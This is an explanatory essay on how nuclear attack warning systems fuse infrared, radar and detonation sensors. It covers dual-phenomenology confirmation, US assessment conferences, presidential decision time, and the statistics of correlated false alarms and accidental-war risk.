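# Multi-sensor fusion and the estimation of nuclear attack size and intent

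## How nuclear attack warning works

Nuclear attack warning means detecting a missile attack while the missiles are in flight and reporting it to whoever could order a response. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first systems for this during the Cold War, after the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) had cut the time between launch and impact to about half an hour. In that time, a warning centre has to work out whether the attack is real, how many missiles are coming, what their targets are, and what the attack is for. It may be meant to disarm the other side or to make a limited threat, or it may have no purpose because somebody launched by mistake.

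No single sensor can answer every question about an attack, so warning centres combine data from several into one estimate, which is called sensor fusion. In American usage, attack assessment is a responsible commander's judgement of whether a reported attack is real, and attack characterization is the estimate of its origin, size, timing and targets. Neither term covers the attack's purpose. Sensors do not measure purpose, so it has to be inferred from the rest of the estimate and the political situation.

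### One missile, minute by minute

During the boost phase of an ICBM fired at a target 10,000 kilometres away, the engines burn and the missile climbs, producing a bright, hot exhaust plume. This phase lasts three to five minutes according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), though solid-fuel missiles typically need only about 170 seconds according to *The "Golden Dome"* (2026). Satellites with infrared sensors are the first to detect the plume, within minutes of liftoff according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026).

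While a missile's engines are burning, an observer can draw only a threat fan, the area in which the missile could land given its known trajectory so far. At burnout the engines stop and the satellites can no longer detect the plume. The last stage, the warheads and any decoys then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes during the midcourse phase. A coasting warhead's speed and direction determine where it will land.

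Ground radars come next, once the missile has risen above their horizon. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them. A radar at sea level can therefore see an object 200 kilometres up only out to about 1,600 kilometres, measured along the ground, and an object 1,000 kilometres up out to about 3,400. Suppose a radar stands under the flight path, 6,000 kilometres from the launch site. On the most fuel-efficient trajectory, basic orbital mechanics puts the missile above that radar's horizon roughly eight minutes after launch, with some 24 minutes still to fly. The first American missile-warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System begun in 1959, had a design goal of 15 to 25 minutes' warning, according to *What is NORAD’s Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*

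The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and it lasts less than a minute. In this example, the warhead hits 32 minutes after launch. The calculation assumes the missile travels at full speed from the start, so real flights take somewhat longer. The American Physical Society estimates about 40 minutes for the 11,000 kilometres from North Korea to Boston.

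Submarines can fire from much closer. The same calculation gives about 13 minutes for a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from 2,500 kilometres away, and a flatter trajectory would shorten that. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the American warning system after a run of false alerts, pointed out in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that SLBMs could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts before the ICBMs arrived. The full warning system might therefore be available only for the few minutes before the first impacts.

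### What the sensors measure and miss

Infrared satellites measure heat. The American ones belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the replacement for the Defense Support Program satellites of the 1970s. *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2023 background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported six SBIRS satellites in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up. At that height a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same wide area all the time. Satellites in highly elliptical orbits carry more sensors and have a better view of the far north.

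The system compares its detections with recorded signatures of earlier missile launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, and Hart and Goldwater described setting the threshold as a continuing problem, because a system that is too insensitive misses launches and one that is too sensitive floods its operators with irrelevant detections. Even a perfect detection of a rocket's plume does not show how many warheads are on board, and these sensors cannot track the missile after burnout.

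Early-warning radars detect objects by their echoes, so they can follow a missile long after its engine has burned out. Repeated echoes give a track, a running estimate of one object's position and velocity. The main American radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, and another, PARCS, is placed to see ICBMs late in their flight. The radars also catalogue satellites and debris as a secondary job, so a rocket body falling out of orbit can appear in the data while operators are watching for missiles. Their main limitation is that they cannot see below the horizon, and newer weapons make this problem worse. General Gregory Guillot, then commander of the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), told the Senate that hypersonic glide vehicles are harder to detect and characterize because they fly low and manoeuvre. Guillot (2024) added that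 China was developing a fractional orbital bombardment system, a weapon that travels part of an orbit before coming down, and that this would further challenge the radars.

The third type of sensor detects nuclear explosions, which military documents call NUDETs. Satellites carry detectors that pick up the flash and radiation of a detonation. These detectors give no warning before a weapon explodes, but afterwards they can establish whether an incoming object was nuclear, which can't be determined from a plume or a radar echo.

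The United States looks for agreement between infrared sensors and radar before it treats a warning as confirmed. A sensor's phenomenology is the physical effect it measures, so confirmation by two types of sensor that measure different effects is called dual phenomenology.

### From detection to assessment

All these sensors report to the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA), which sends their reports and the commanders' assessments to national leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the system's goal as determining whether an attack is under way against North America, or against American assets or allies elsewhere.

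A detailed public account of the procedure comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command, the command responsible for nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request in 2018. Hayes (2026) published it in July 2026 with a commentary, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, and cautioned that a later instruction may have superseded it. The Congressional Research Service records that Space Command became independent of Strategic Command in 2018, so some of the organisation has certainly changed. The broad structure was still in place in December 2022, when a U.S. Space Force (2022) directive assigned missile warning and detonation detection to warning units as part of ITW/AA.

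The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a missile launch or nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise such as aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means deciding whether a detected event is a threat, based on characteristics such as its location and direction of flight. A missile is a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, interests or allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centres, by computer link or voice, with enough detail to establish who launched what, when and where.

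Each role involves a trade-off between doing the job well and producing false reports. Commanders adjust the balance differently for regional and strategic warning, but according to the instruction the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles in a regional war, where troops may have only minutes to take cover, the instruction favours what it calls assured warning, which means reporting at once and accepting more false alarms. Strategic warning, which could lead to a nuclear decision, has to be unambiguous as well as timely. Both kinds use the same infrared satellites and some of the same ground stations, so a fault in the shared equipment could affect both.

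Humans are responsible for assessment, which follows notification. At the warning centre, a cell called the Missile and Space Domain correlates the reports on an event, works out the characteristics of the attack and makes a recommendation to the NORAD commander, who then assesses whether North America is under attack. Other regional commanders report on attacks against forces and allies in their own areas. The head of Strategic Command covers attacks on American spacecraft and nuclear explosions in space, and takes over if a regional commander cannot make an assessment. Every nuclear detonation needs its own assessment, even if the commander has already judged earlier events in the same attack to be real.

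Hayes doubts that the insistence on unambiguous information is realistic. Information in a crisis is normally degraded, and Hayes regards a system designed around the opposite assumption as "often misleading if not delusional". The instruction does show commanders where sensor coverage is incomplete, by rating infrared and radar coverage of each threat area as green at 75 percent or more, yellow down to 25 percent and red below that. It also has crews pass sensor data by voice if the data lines or the computers fail. These measures help more with missing information than with a complete, clear report that is wrong.

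### The ladder of conferences

Commanders assess a warning in telephone conferences, which bring in more senior people as the threat grows more credible. Hart and Goldwater describe the three levels of conference as they were in 1980.

A missile display conference links the duty officers at the main command posts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pentagon's command centre opened the conference while NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites. The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. In 1979 there were 1,544 such conferences for harmless events or changes to the sensors, and another 78 for detections that might have been a threat.

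If the NORAD commander judged a threat possible, a threat assessment conference followed. It included senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it could direct first steps to protect the forces, such as readying command aircraft for takeoff. Only four took place in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and two of those began with false data from the computer and communications systems when no sensor had detected anything. Another was called in March 1980 during an ordinary Soviet test because one missile's threat fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive. The conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, inside the Soviet Union.

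The missile attack conference is the highest level of conference, and the one that brings in the president. No missile attack conference had ever been held when Hart and Goldwater wrote.

NORAD's confidence in its assessment determined how quickly a warning escalated. A White House table of notifications from February 1977, also in the National Security Archive, shows that a threat assessment conference went straight to a missile attack conference if NORAD's assessment was "medium" or "high". The table gives no probability for either word. It also shows that the president was brought in late. A threat assessment conference reached only a duty officer of the White House communications staff, and even in a missile attack conference the president joined at the request of the senior officer on the line. The conferences may have different names today, since the 2011 instruction refers to a "National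 Event" and a "National Threat" conference.

### Launch on warning and the minutes left

The time pressure comes largely from the option to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive, so that missiles in fixed silos are gone when the silos are hit. Strategic Command prefers the term "launch under attack", which SIPRI says means almost the same but implies more confidence that the attack is real. In the United States, only the president can give the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces that rule to 1948 and notes that the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024.

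An ICBM's flight takes thirty minutes, and estimates of the president's decision time depend on what is subtracted from that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) subtracts only the launch procedures, two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves 28 and 18 minutes for warning and decision together. A silo-based missile also needs time to get clear of the attack. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, which leaves 23 minutes. Detection, radar confirmation and the conferences must also fit into that time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service conclude that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes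 at best.

An attack that opened with submarine missiles would leave even less time. They would hit 13 minutes after launch, and the Minuteman missiles would need seven of those minutes to get away, leaving six for everything from the first infrared detection to the president's order.

The Carnegie Endowment (2019) says such haste could lead the president to fail to respond to a real attack or to respond to a false one. Its proposed remedy, "decide under attack", would let the president order a delayed response. Decades earlier, a critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

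### Russia and China

Russia, like the United States, has a large warning and command system of Cold War origin under a single decision-maker, while China's is much simpler and has little old hardware to replace, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. Public information on the sensors is more limited and older. As of 2023, SIPRI described Russia as keeping a launch-on-warning posture, supported by ground radars and a new generation of satellites that did not yet appear to match the US SBIRS. China relied on ground radars until it began developing warning satellites in 2013. The Pentagon estimated in 2022 that at least three were in orbit, though China officially lists them as communications satellites. Early detection mattered less to China because it historically kept its nuclear forces at low readiness and did not plan to fire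 them within minutes.

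## Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, describes dual phenomenology as two independent information sources that use different physical principles and concern the same event. Suppose infrared satellites detect a plume over a missile field, and a radar later tracks an object whose path began there. Both detections concern the same event, but the satellites detected heat and the radar detected radio echoes, and neither sensor used the other's data.

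Checking one type of sensor against the other is useful because they make different mistakes. Sunlight reflecting off cloud can look like a plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Hart and Goldwater record that in October 1979 a warning radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and impact. The rocket body was dead, so it had no plume for a satellite to detect.

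According to Cortino and Murphy, the Air Force completed its first missile-warning radars in 1961 but did not launch the Defense Support Program's infrared satellites until the 1970s. The United States could not have combined the two before then. In October 1980, Hart and Goldwater called dual phenomenology a "fundamental and critical design feature" of many years' standing, so the practice probably dates from the early or middle 1970s. It is unclear who introduced it or whether it began as a rule. The Air Force may simply have found the cross-check useful once it had both systems.

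### Checks that resemble it

Stereo coverage means two infrared satellites watch the same area from different angles. One satellite gives only a direction to a missile's plume, but the lines of sight from two satellites cross at a point, which fixes the plume's position in three dimensions. Hayes reports that Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, SI 534-16, required stereo coverage of an entire area before crews could rate the Defense Support Program's sensors green for regional warning. A second satellite can also expose a fault in the first. But both satellites measure heat, so a real heat source other than a missile, such as a jet's afterburner, could look like a missile on both.

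A single sensor can also produce two messages. The warning system sends each report along a fast communications path and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the duplicate. Operators also sometimes report one missile under two track numbers by mistake, an error termed a "double release" in the instruction.

In 1980 the main command posts had two displays of data on submarine-launched missiles, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD after processing. After false alerts that June, the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, told its duty officer to compare the two displays, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber crews. This comparison can expose a fault in NORAD's computers or communications, which is what had gone wrong that June, but not a faulty sensor, because the error would appear on both displays.

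Two operators can catch each other's misreadings, and requiring them to agree stops either from acting alone, but they are still looking at the same data.

The Theater Event System, which handles regional missile warning, uses two-action release in peacetime. To send a missile report, a single operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice. This prevents accidental transmissions. A site commander may switch to a single action in a crisis or war.

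### Three hard cases

Two infrared satellites providing stereo coverage are unlikely to report the same glint of sunlight, because a mirror-like reflection travels in a narrow beam and a satellite thousands of kilometres from the first will usually miss it. If both report the glint, their reports still rest on one physical effect and do not amount to dual phenomenology.

Suppose operators use a satellite's report to decide where to point a radar. The radar still measures echoes of its own pulses and should detect nothing if nothing is there, so a detection counts as confirmation. But the cue makes the radar less independent. If operators search only where the satellite data directs them, the radar will miss any launch that the satellites miss. Operators who expect a missile might also accept a weaker echo than usual, or mistake passing debris for the missile. The confirmation is stronger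 if the radar's own track, projected backwards, leads to the reported launch point.

Sources disagree about whether a nuclear detonation detector can provide the second report. Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed government research on these detectors, think it can. Their article *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018) gives infrared and detonation sensors as its example of two independent sources. The Pentagon handbook's example is infrared and radar. Strategic Command graded detonation detectors too, but counted only infrared and radar towards warning coverage.

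Nuño and Standley are right about the physics, since a detonation detector measures the flash, electromagnetic pulse and radiation of an explosion. But it can confirm an attack only after a weapon has exploded, which is too late to warn of the first warhead. It could still help if the attack began with an explosion in space, meant to disable satellites and electronics while other warheads were on their way.

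### How commanders measure coverage

SI 534-16 defines warning coverage by the system's ability "to provide dual phenomenology detection of ICBM and SLBM launches". Commanders determine this coverage from separate colour grades for infrared and radar. Yellow starts at 25 percent of a threat area and green at 75 percent.

Infrared and radar can each be graded green for covering 75 percent of the area, but if their gaps are in different places, only 50 percent is covered by both. If each is graded yellow for covering 40 percent, the areas they cover might not overlap at all. The passages Hayes quotes include no formula for combining the grades, so it is unclear how far commanders allow for this. The grades also measure area rather than the number of missiles, so a small gap matters a great deal if it contains most of the launchers.

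### What kind of rule it is

American descriptions of dual phenomenology vary widely in strength. Hart and Goldwater called it an "important cross-check for evaluating ambiguous data". According to the US Department of Defense, having two sources helps to clarify the situation and ensures the highest possible credibility for an assessment. Under this standard of confidence, an assessment based on one type of sensor would be less credible but not invalid. According to the handbook, the assessment also depends partly on the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the sensor information is valid.

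Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) set out a stricter version in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress. They write that warning signals "must satisfy dual phenomenological criteria" before anyone can judge them a viable threat. This procedural requirement for assessors is the second of three checks they describe. In the first, analysts judge whether the data is plausible given the international situation. In the third, a conference brings in other sources of information.

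Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, write about China, but they describe American practice as requiring two sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. Read literally, that requirement would limit what the president can order.

The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the president's authority. None of these sources cites a law that requires two types of sensor. Chambers and colleagues trace the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to the Constitution, and they want conference procedures to keep deferring to it. The Carnegie Endowment likewise treats an immediate response as the president's choice, even if the president is not certain the information is accurate. None of them states explicitly whether a president could act on data from only one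 type of sensor, but probably no law would prevent it. Such a law would also let an enemy block a response by destroying the radars.

A procedural requirement could still matter a great deal, because it affects what the president hears and when. The requirement evidently did not apply to threat assessment conferences, the middle level of conference, since the Mount Hebo radar's report led to one in 1979 and false computer data led to two more.

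It is less clear whether the two-sensor requirement applied to the highest level, the missile attack conference. Under the White House table of 1977, a "medium" assessment from NORAD was enough to convene one. The table does not specify whether one type of sensor could justify "medium". If it could, the president might have joined the call before any radar had confirmed the attack.

### The cost in time

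Waiting for a second type of sensor leaves less time for a decision. In the earlier example of an ICBM fired from 10,000 kilometres away, the missile rises above the radar's horizon about eight minutes after launch. If infrared satellites report it after two minutes, confirmation by radar takes about another six.

The warhead lands at minute 32, and American Minuteman missiles need about seven minutes to get clear, so the president would have to order their launch by minute 25. That leaves 23 minutes after the infrared report, or 17 after the radar report. Waiting for the radar takes up about a quarter of the available time.

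Officers can still use some of that time. In the procedure Hart and Goldwater describe, the command posts began to confer on any sign of a real threat, even an ambiguous one, so officers could study the infrared data and bring in senior people before the radar data arrived. According to another article in War on the Rocks, setting aside five minutes for the launch sequence leaves 25 minutes for detection by both satellites and radar, operator assessment, communication with the president and the decision itself.

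The wait is shorter for a submarine-launched missile fired from 2,500 kilometres away. By the same simplified calculation, it would rise above the horizon of a coastal radar near its target about two and a half minutes after launch, though a real missile would take somewhat longer. But the president would have only the first six minutes to give the order, so even one extra minute of waiting would take up a large part of that time.

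Requiring agreement also makes it more likely that a real event goes unreported, since one sensor's failure is enough to prevent a report. Nuño and Standley describe this problem in the detonation-detection system, where ground software may wait for several sensors to agree before issuing a report. Insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome". The government can compensate by deploying more sensors, but that costs money. Dual phenomenology for missiles has a similar effect if commanders treat it as a strict requirement, and a weaker one if they treat it as a standard of confidence.

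Regional commanders have settled the same trade-off differently by adopting assured warning. Mobile ground stations in the region can receive data directly from up to three infrared satellites, which saves the time of sending it through the United States. The first unit to detect a launch opens a voice conference and announces which country is nearest the launch and whether there was one missile or several. The Missile Warning Center then works out whether the data is real. If the report was false, the unit that sent it cancels it.

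A false alarm does troops in the region little harm, but a late warning could kill them. Cancelling a strategic warning, however, is useless once missiles have left their silos in response. Crews therefore need to know whether the missile they are reporting is regional or strategic. Strategic Command treats confusing the two as an error because each label triggers different actions further up the chain of command.

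### Weapons the rule fits badly

The definition of warning coverage mentions only ICBMs and SLBMs. Both suit dual phenomenology because their large rocket motors give off a lot of heat and the missiles then climb high enough for distant radars to detect them. Cruise missiles and bombers do not climb that high, and Richter and Tom point out that they also emit weak infrared signatures and do not follow predictable ballistic paths.

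Radar also has trouble detecting low-flying cruise missiles. *Sensors and Command and Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Earth's curvature forces ground radars to stand well forward, near the likely launch sites. A radar at sea level can detect a cruise missile flying 50 metres above the sea only within about 25 kilometres, a distance the missile covers in under two minutes at 800 kilometres an hour. Raising the radar to 3,000 metres would extend the range to about 220 kilometres, or 16 minutes of flight. A programme of elevated sensors gave the United States some of this ability, but Chambers and colleagues report that it was suspended in 2015.

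General Gene Renuart, then commander of NORAD, told Congress that a simple missile launched from just off the American coast was one of the command's greatest challenges. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying that detection of such missiles was "limited to the existing radar systems". If the infrared satellites detect nothing, no second type of sensor can confirm a radar report, however long commanders wait.

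A bomber at 10,000 metres is easier to confirm because the same radar could detect it about 360 kilometres away, with 27 minutes of flight remaining. That may leave time to send an aircraft to look at it, which would check the radar detection using a second physical effect.

Rockets launch hypersonic glide vehicles, so infrared satellites can detect the start of the flight, but the vehicles then travel much lower than a ballistic warhead. A radar at sea level can detect an object 50 kilometres up only within about 800 kilometres, and a vehicle moving at five kilometres a second crosses that distance in less than three minutes. Radar confirmation would come too late to launch Minuteman missiles from silos near that radar, unless another radar further forward had already detected the vehicle.

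## What independence between sensors is worth

Two kinds of sensor can measure different physical effects and still make the same mistake at the same time. Confirmation depends on a stricter property called conditional independence. Two sensors have this property if, once we know whether an attack is under way, one sensor's report doesn't help us predict the other's.

Infrared and radar reports are not independent, because a real missile sets off both. They can still be conditionally independent, meaning that once it is known whether there is a missile, one report does not make the other more or less likely. Suppose there is no attack and a satellite has mistaken sunlit cloud for a plume. If the radar is no more likely than usual to report a missile, its errors are independent of the satellite's, and agreement between the two is strong evidence of a real missile. Their agreement is weaker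 evidence if whatever misled the satellite also makes a false radar report more likely.

Sensors that rely on different physical effects avoid one shared source of error, but they can still have others in common. For example, a radar and a satellite can both give wrong results at the same time if their data pass through the same faulty computer. Two identical radars may not fail together if their electrical faults are unrelated.

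### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose infrared and radar sensors each falsely report an attack with probability 1 in 1,000 in any given time window. If their errors are independent, the probability that both falsely report an attack in the same window is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose that some of these errors have a common cause that makes both sensors err together. Call each sensor's false-alarm probability p, and the fraction of its errors with a shared cause b. The shared cause produces a double false alarm with probability bp. Each sensor's other errors have probability (1 − b)p and coincide only by chance, so:

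probability of a double false alarm ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If b is 1 percent, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is just under one in a million. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the independent rate, even though 99 percent of each sensor's errors are independent of the other's. If b is 10 percent, the total is about a hundred times the independent rate.

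Bayes' rule uses these rates to calculate the odds of a real attack, multiplying the odds before the reports by the probability of the reports if there is an attack, divided by their probability if there isn't. Suppose the prior probability of an attack in a given window is 1 in 10 million, and each sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks, independently of the other. A real attack then has a 98 percent chance of being reported by both.

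With independent errors, the ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.000001, or 980,000. The odds of a real attack are then about 1 to 10, a probability of 9 percent. With the 1 percent shared cause, the ratio drops to about 89,000 and the odds to about 1 to 110, a probability of 0.9 percent. A report from only one sensor would give odds of about 1 to 10,000.

If each window lasts half an hour, a real attack would come about once every 570 years at these rates. Independent sensors would produce a double false alarm every 57 years, and sensors with the shared cause about every five years.

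Better sensors do not remove the effect of a shared cause of error. An independent radar report multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. With the shared cause, it multiplies them by about 90, and reducing the radar's other errors could not raise that above 100, because at least 1 percent of the satellite's false alarms would still coincide with a false radar report. Cutting both sensors' error rates tenfold reduces double false alarms a hundredfold if the errors are independent, but only about elevenfold if 1 percent of them still have a shared cause.

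The prior matters even more. If a crisis raised the probability of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per window, one sensor's report would make the odds of an attack about even. Two reports would raise the odds to 980 to 1 if the sensors' errors were independent, and to 89 to 1 with the shared cause. Either result would probably convince a president, but the confidence would come largely from the prior, which no sensor measures.

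Errors can also cluster when no single fault triggers both sensors. Suppose bad conditions raise both sensors' false-alarm probabilities to 1 in 20 during the same 1 percent of windows, and each sensor's average over all windows is 1 in 1,000. Even if the sensors err independently within every window, double false alarms are 25 times as common as they would be if each sensor's probability were always 1 in 1,000. Nearly all the double alarms fall in the bad windows.

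Officers can also check whether the reports agree on details such as the launch area. If false reports were scattered at random over 100 possible launch areas, requiring both sensors to report the same area would cut the probability of a chance agreement from one in a million to one in 100 million. The check would rarely catch false reports with a shared cause, such as a test recording, because both sensors would normally report the same launch area. It is also weaker if the sensors' position errors are correlated.

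### Requiring both sensors or either

A warning centre could report an attack only when both sensors detect it, or when either one does. With independent errors and the same hypothetical figures, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | False alarms per window | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
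| Any two of three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring any two of three independent sensors to report an attack produces far fewer false alarms and missed attacks than relying on one sensor. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that lowering the probability of one kind of error necessarily raises the other. That is true of the choice between requiring reports from both of two sensors and accepting a report from either, but not of replacing one sensor with a two-of-three rule.

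Shared causes of error most weaken the protection each rule is meant to provide. Under the "both" rule, they multiply false alarms, as in the earlier example. Under the "either" rule, they multiply missed attacks. If 1 percent of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, the rate of missed attacks doubles to about 2 in 10,000, while the false alarm rate hardly changes. Strategic warning leans towards "both", so it is most vulnerable to events that trigger two sensors at once. Regional warning accepts a report from one type of sensor to save time, so it is more vulnerable to an event that blinds all of them.

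### Where dependence comes from

Shared processing is the most obvious way for sensors to lose their independence. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, command posts could check NORAD's data on submarine-launched missiles against direct displays from the satellites and the Pave Paws coastal radars. Data from the other radars, including those that would confirm an ICBM attack, went only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. For an ICBM warning, the other command posts therefore had direct data only from the satellites, and a fault at NORAD could have given them a false radar confirmation.

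NORAD spokesmen estimated that its computers and communications produced false information two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no record of these incidents before June 1980. The false data behind the alerts of November 1979 and June 1980 came from this shared equipment. A learned model that combined both sensors' data into one output would be another shared processor.

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, as Hayes describes it, allows two fixed ground sites to process infrared satellite data in parallel, with one as the prime site and the other as backup. The backup protects against a fire or power failure at the prime site, but not against a software error if both sites run the same program.

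Using different programs avoids a shared programming error, but the programs can disagree. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), then head of Congress's audit agency, testified that NORAD and the other command posts did not process data identically and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980 and removed about half of the differences by 1985. Consistent results make a conference easier to run, but some of those differences could have exposed a programming error.

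Cueing a radar with satellite reports also makes the radar depend on the satellites. If cueing leads operators to accept weaker echoes, raising the radar's false-alarm probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the radar's report multiplies the odds of an attack by 99 instead of 990. If the radar searches only where a satellite directs it, an "either" rule misses 1 attack in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Under a "both" rule, this limited search causes no extra misses, because an attack the satellites miss would go unconfirmed anyway. Cueing may even reduce misses under that rule by making the radar more likely to detect a missile that the satellites have found.

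One outside event can affect several sensors. A solar storm can disturb both radars and satellite electronics. Marsh describes NORAD's check for this in the 1980s, a Solar Center in its command complex that reported solar activity whenever the system indicated a launch. A harmless rocket is harder to rule out because it has a real plume and returns real radar echoes. Infrared and radar sensors would both correctly detect it, but their agreement would not show whether it was part of an attack, so dual phenomenology protects mainly against false detections.

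An adversary can deliberately make the sensors fail together, so multiplying their separate error rates no longer gives a meaningful answer. To fake a confirmed attack, an adversary would have to deceive both types of sensor, but disabling either type would be enough to prevent confirmation of a real attack. Marsh's calculations left out sabotage and assumed that communications would work until the missiles landed. Marsh acknowledges in the thesis that a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere could disrupt long-range communications as early as seven minutes after a submarine launched its missiles.

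The last source is the expectation of attack that operators share in a crisis. According to Marsh, NORAD reported high confidence in peacetime only when two families of sensors had confirmed a threat. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes a different account from Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command. Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two could justify high confidence.

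This looks like the two-of-three rule, but intelligence is a poor third sensor because during a crisis it may point towards an attack for weeks. In that time, a single false report from either a satellite or a radar would satisfy the rule. In the hypothetical example, that raises the rate of false alarms nearly 700-fold, from 3 in a million to 1 in 500.

Blair also reported that NORAD worried enough about sabotage and jamming to treat an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a positive sign of attack. An ordinary breakdown could then count as a detection. Political tension can also be counted twice as evidence, if NORAD reports high confidence partly because of it and the president then finds the report more believable for the same reason.

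Russian practice may change in a similar way. The appendix cites *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book edited by the analyst Pavel Podvig, which says that satellite signals may matter less once forces are on high alert. The Russian system could also send a missile-attack signal based on radar data alone, though it might then apply stricter criteria and track the targets for longer. Those precautions would make up for some of the lost satellite confirmation, but they would take time.

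### Estimates of the risk of accidental war

Researchers in the 1980s tried to calculate how often false alarms might lead to nuclear war. Their main evidence was conference counts that NORAD released. Marsh's thesis gives these counts for seven years.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
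| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh attributed the apparent rise in alarms to more sensitive equipment, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the increase does not show that the sensors became less reliable.

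Marsh compared two launch policies, defining them more narrowly than most writers do. "Launch on warning" meant launching after one family of sensors had reported an attack, and "launch under attack" meant waiting for two. Marsh counted the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and divided them by six years, although the table covers seven, to get a rate of one a year. Under launch on warning, a false alarm that could lead to war would therefore arise about once a year. War would follow only if the alarm lasted long enough and the president acted on a low-confidence report.

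Under the two-sensor policy, a second false alarm would have to overlap with the first for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allowed for launching missiles. For a supposed ICBM attack, it would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh treated false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. At one alarm a year, the probability of another within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or 0.000051. Marsh took the reciprocal to get an expected wait of 19,467 years. For a supposed submarine attack, it was about 58,400 years. Marsh thought both figures were underestimates because the calculation also counted pairs of alarms from the same family of sensors.

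These long waits depend almost entirely on the assumption that the alarms are independent. If 1 percent of false alarms had a cause that triggered both families of sensors, at one alarm a year a double alarm would occur about once a century, nearly 200 times as often as Marsh calculated.

The six cases were also a poor fit for the calculation because they mix sensor errors, computer faults and a real missile launch, so their count does not give the false-alarm rate of either family of sensors. Of the four conferences that Hart and Goldwater list for 1979 and 1980, one began with a radar's false report and another with a real Soviet training launch, although Marsh wrote that the sensor site had no launch on its display in any of the six cases.

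Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a much more alarming result from NORAD's data. They concluded that under a launch-on-warning posture, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis. An earlier model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that war would follow if a conference outlasted the time available for a decision. Marsh had already objected that this way of counting did not match NORAD's own definition of a false alarm, and that the difference might affect their conclusions.

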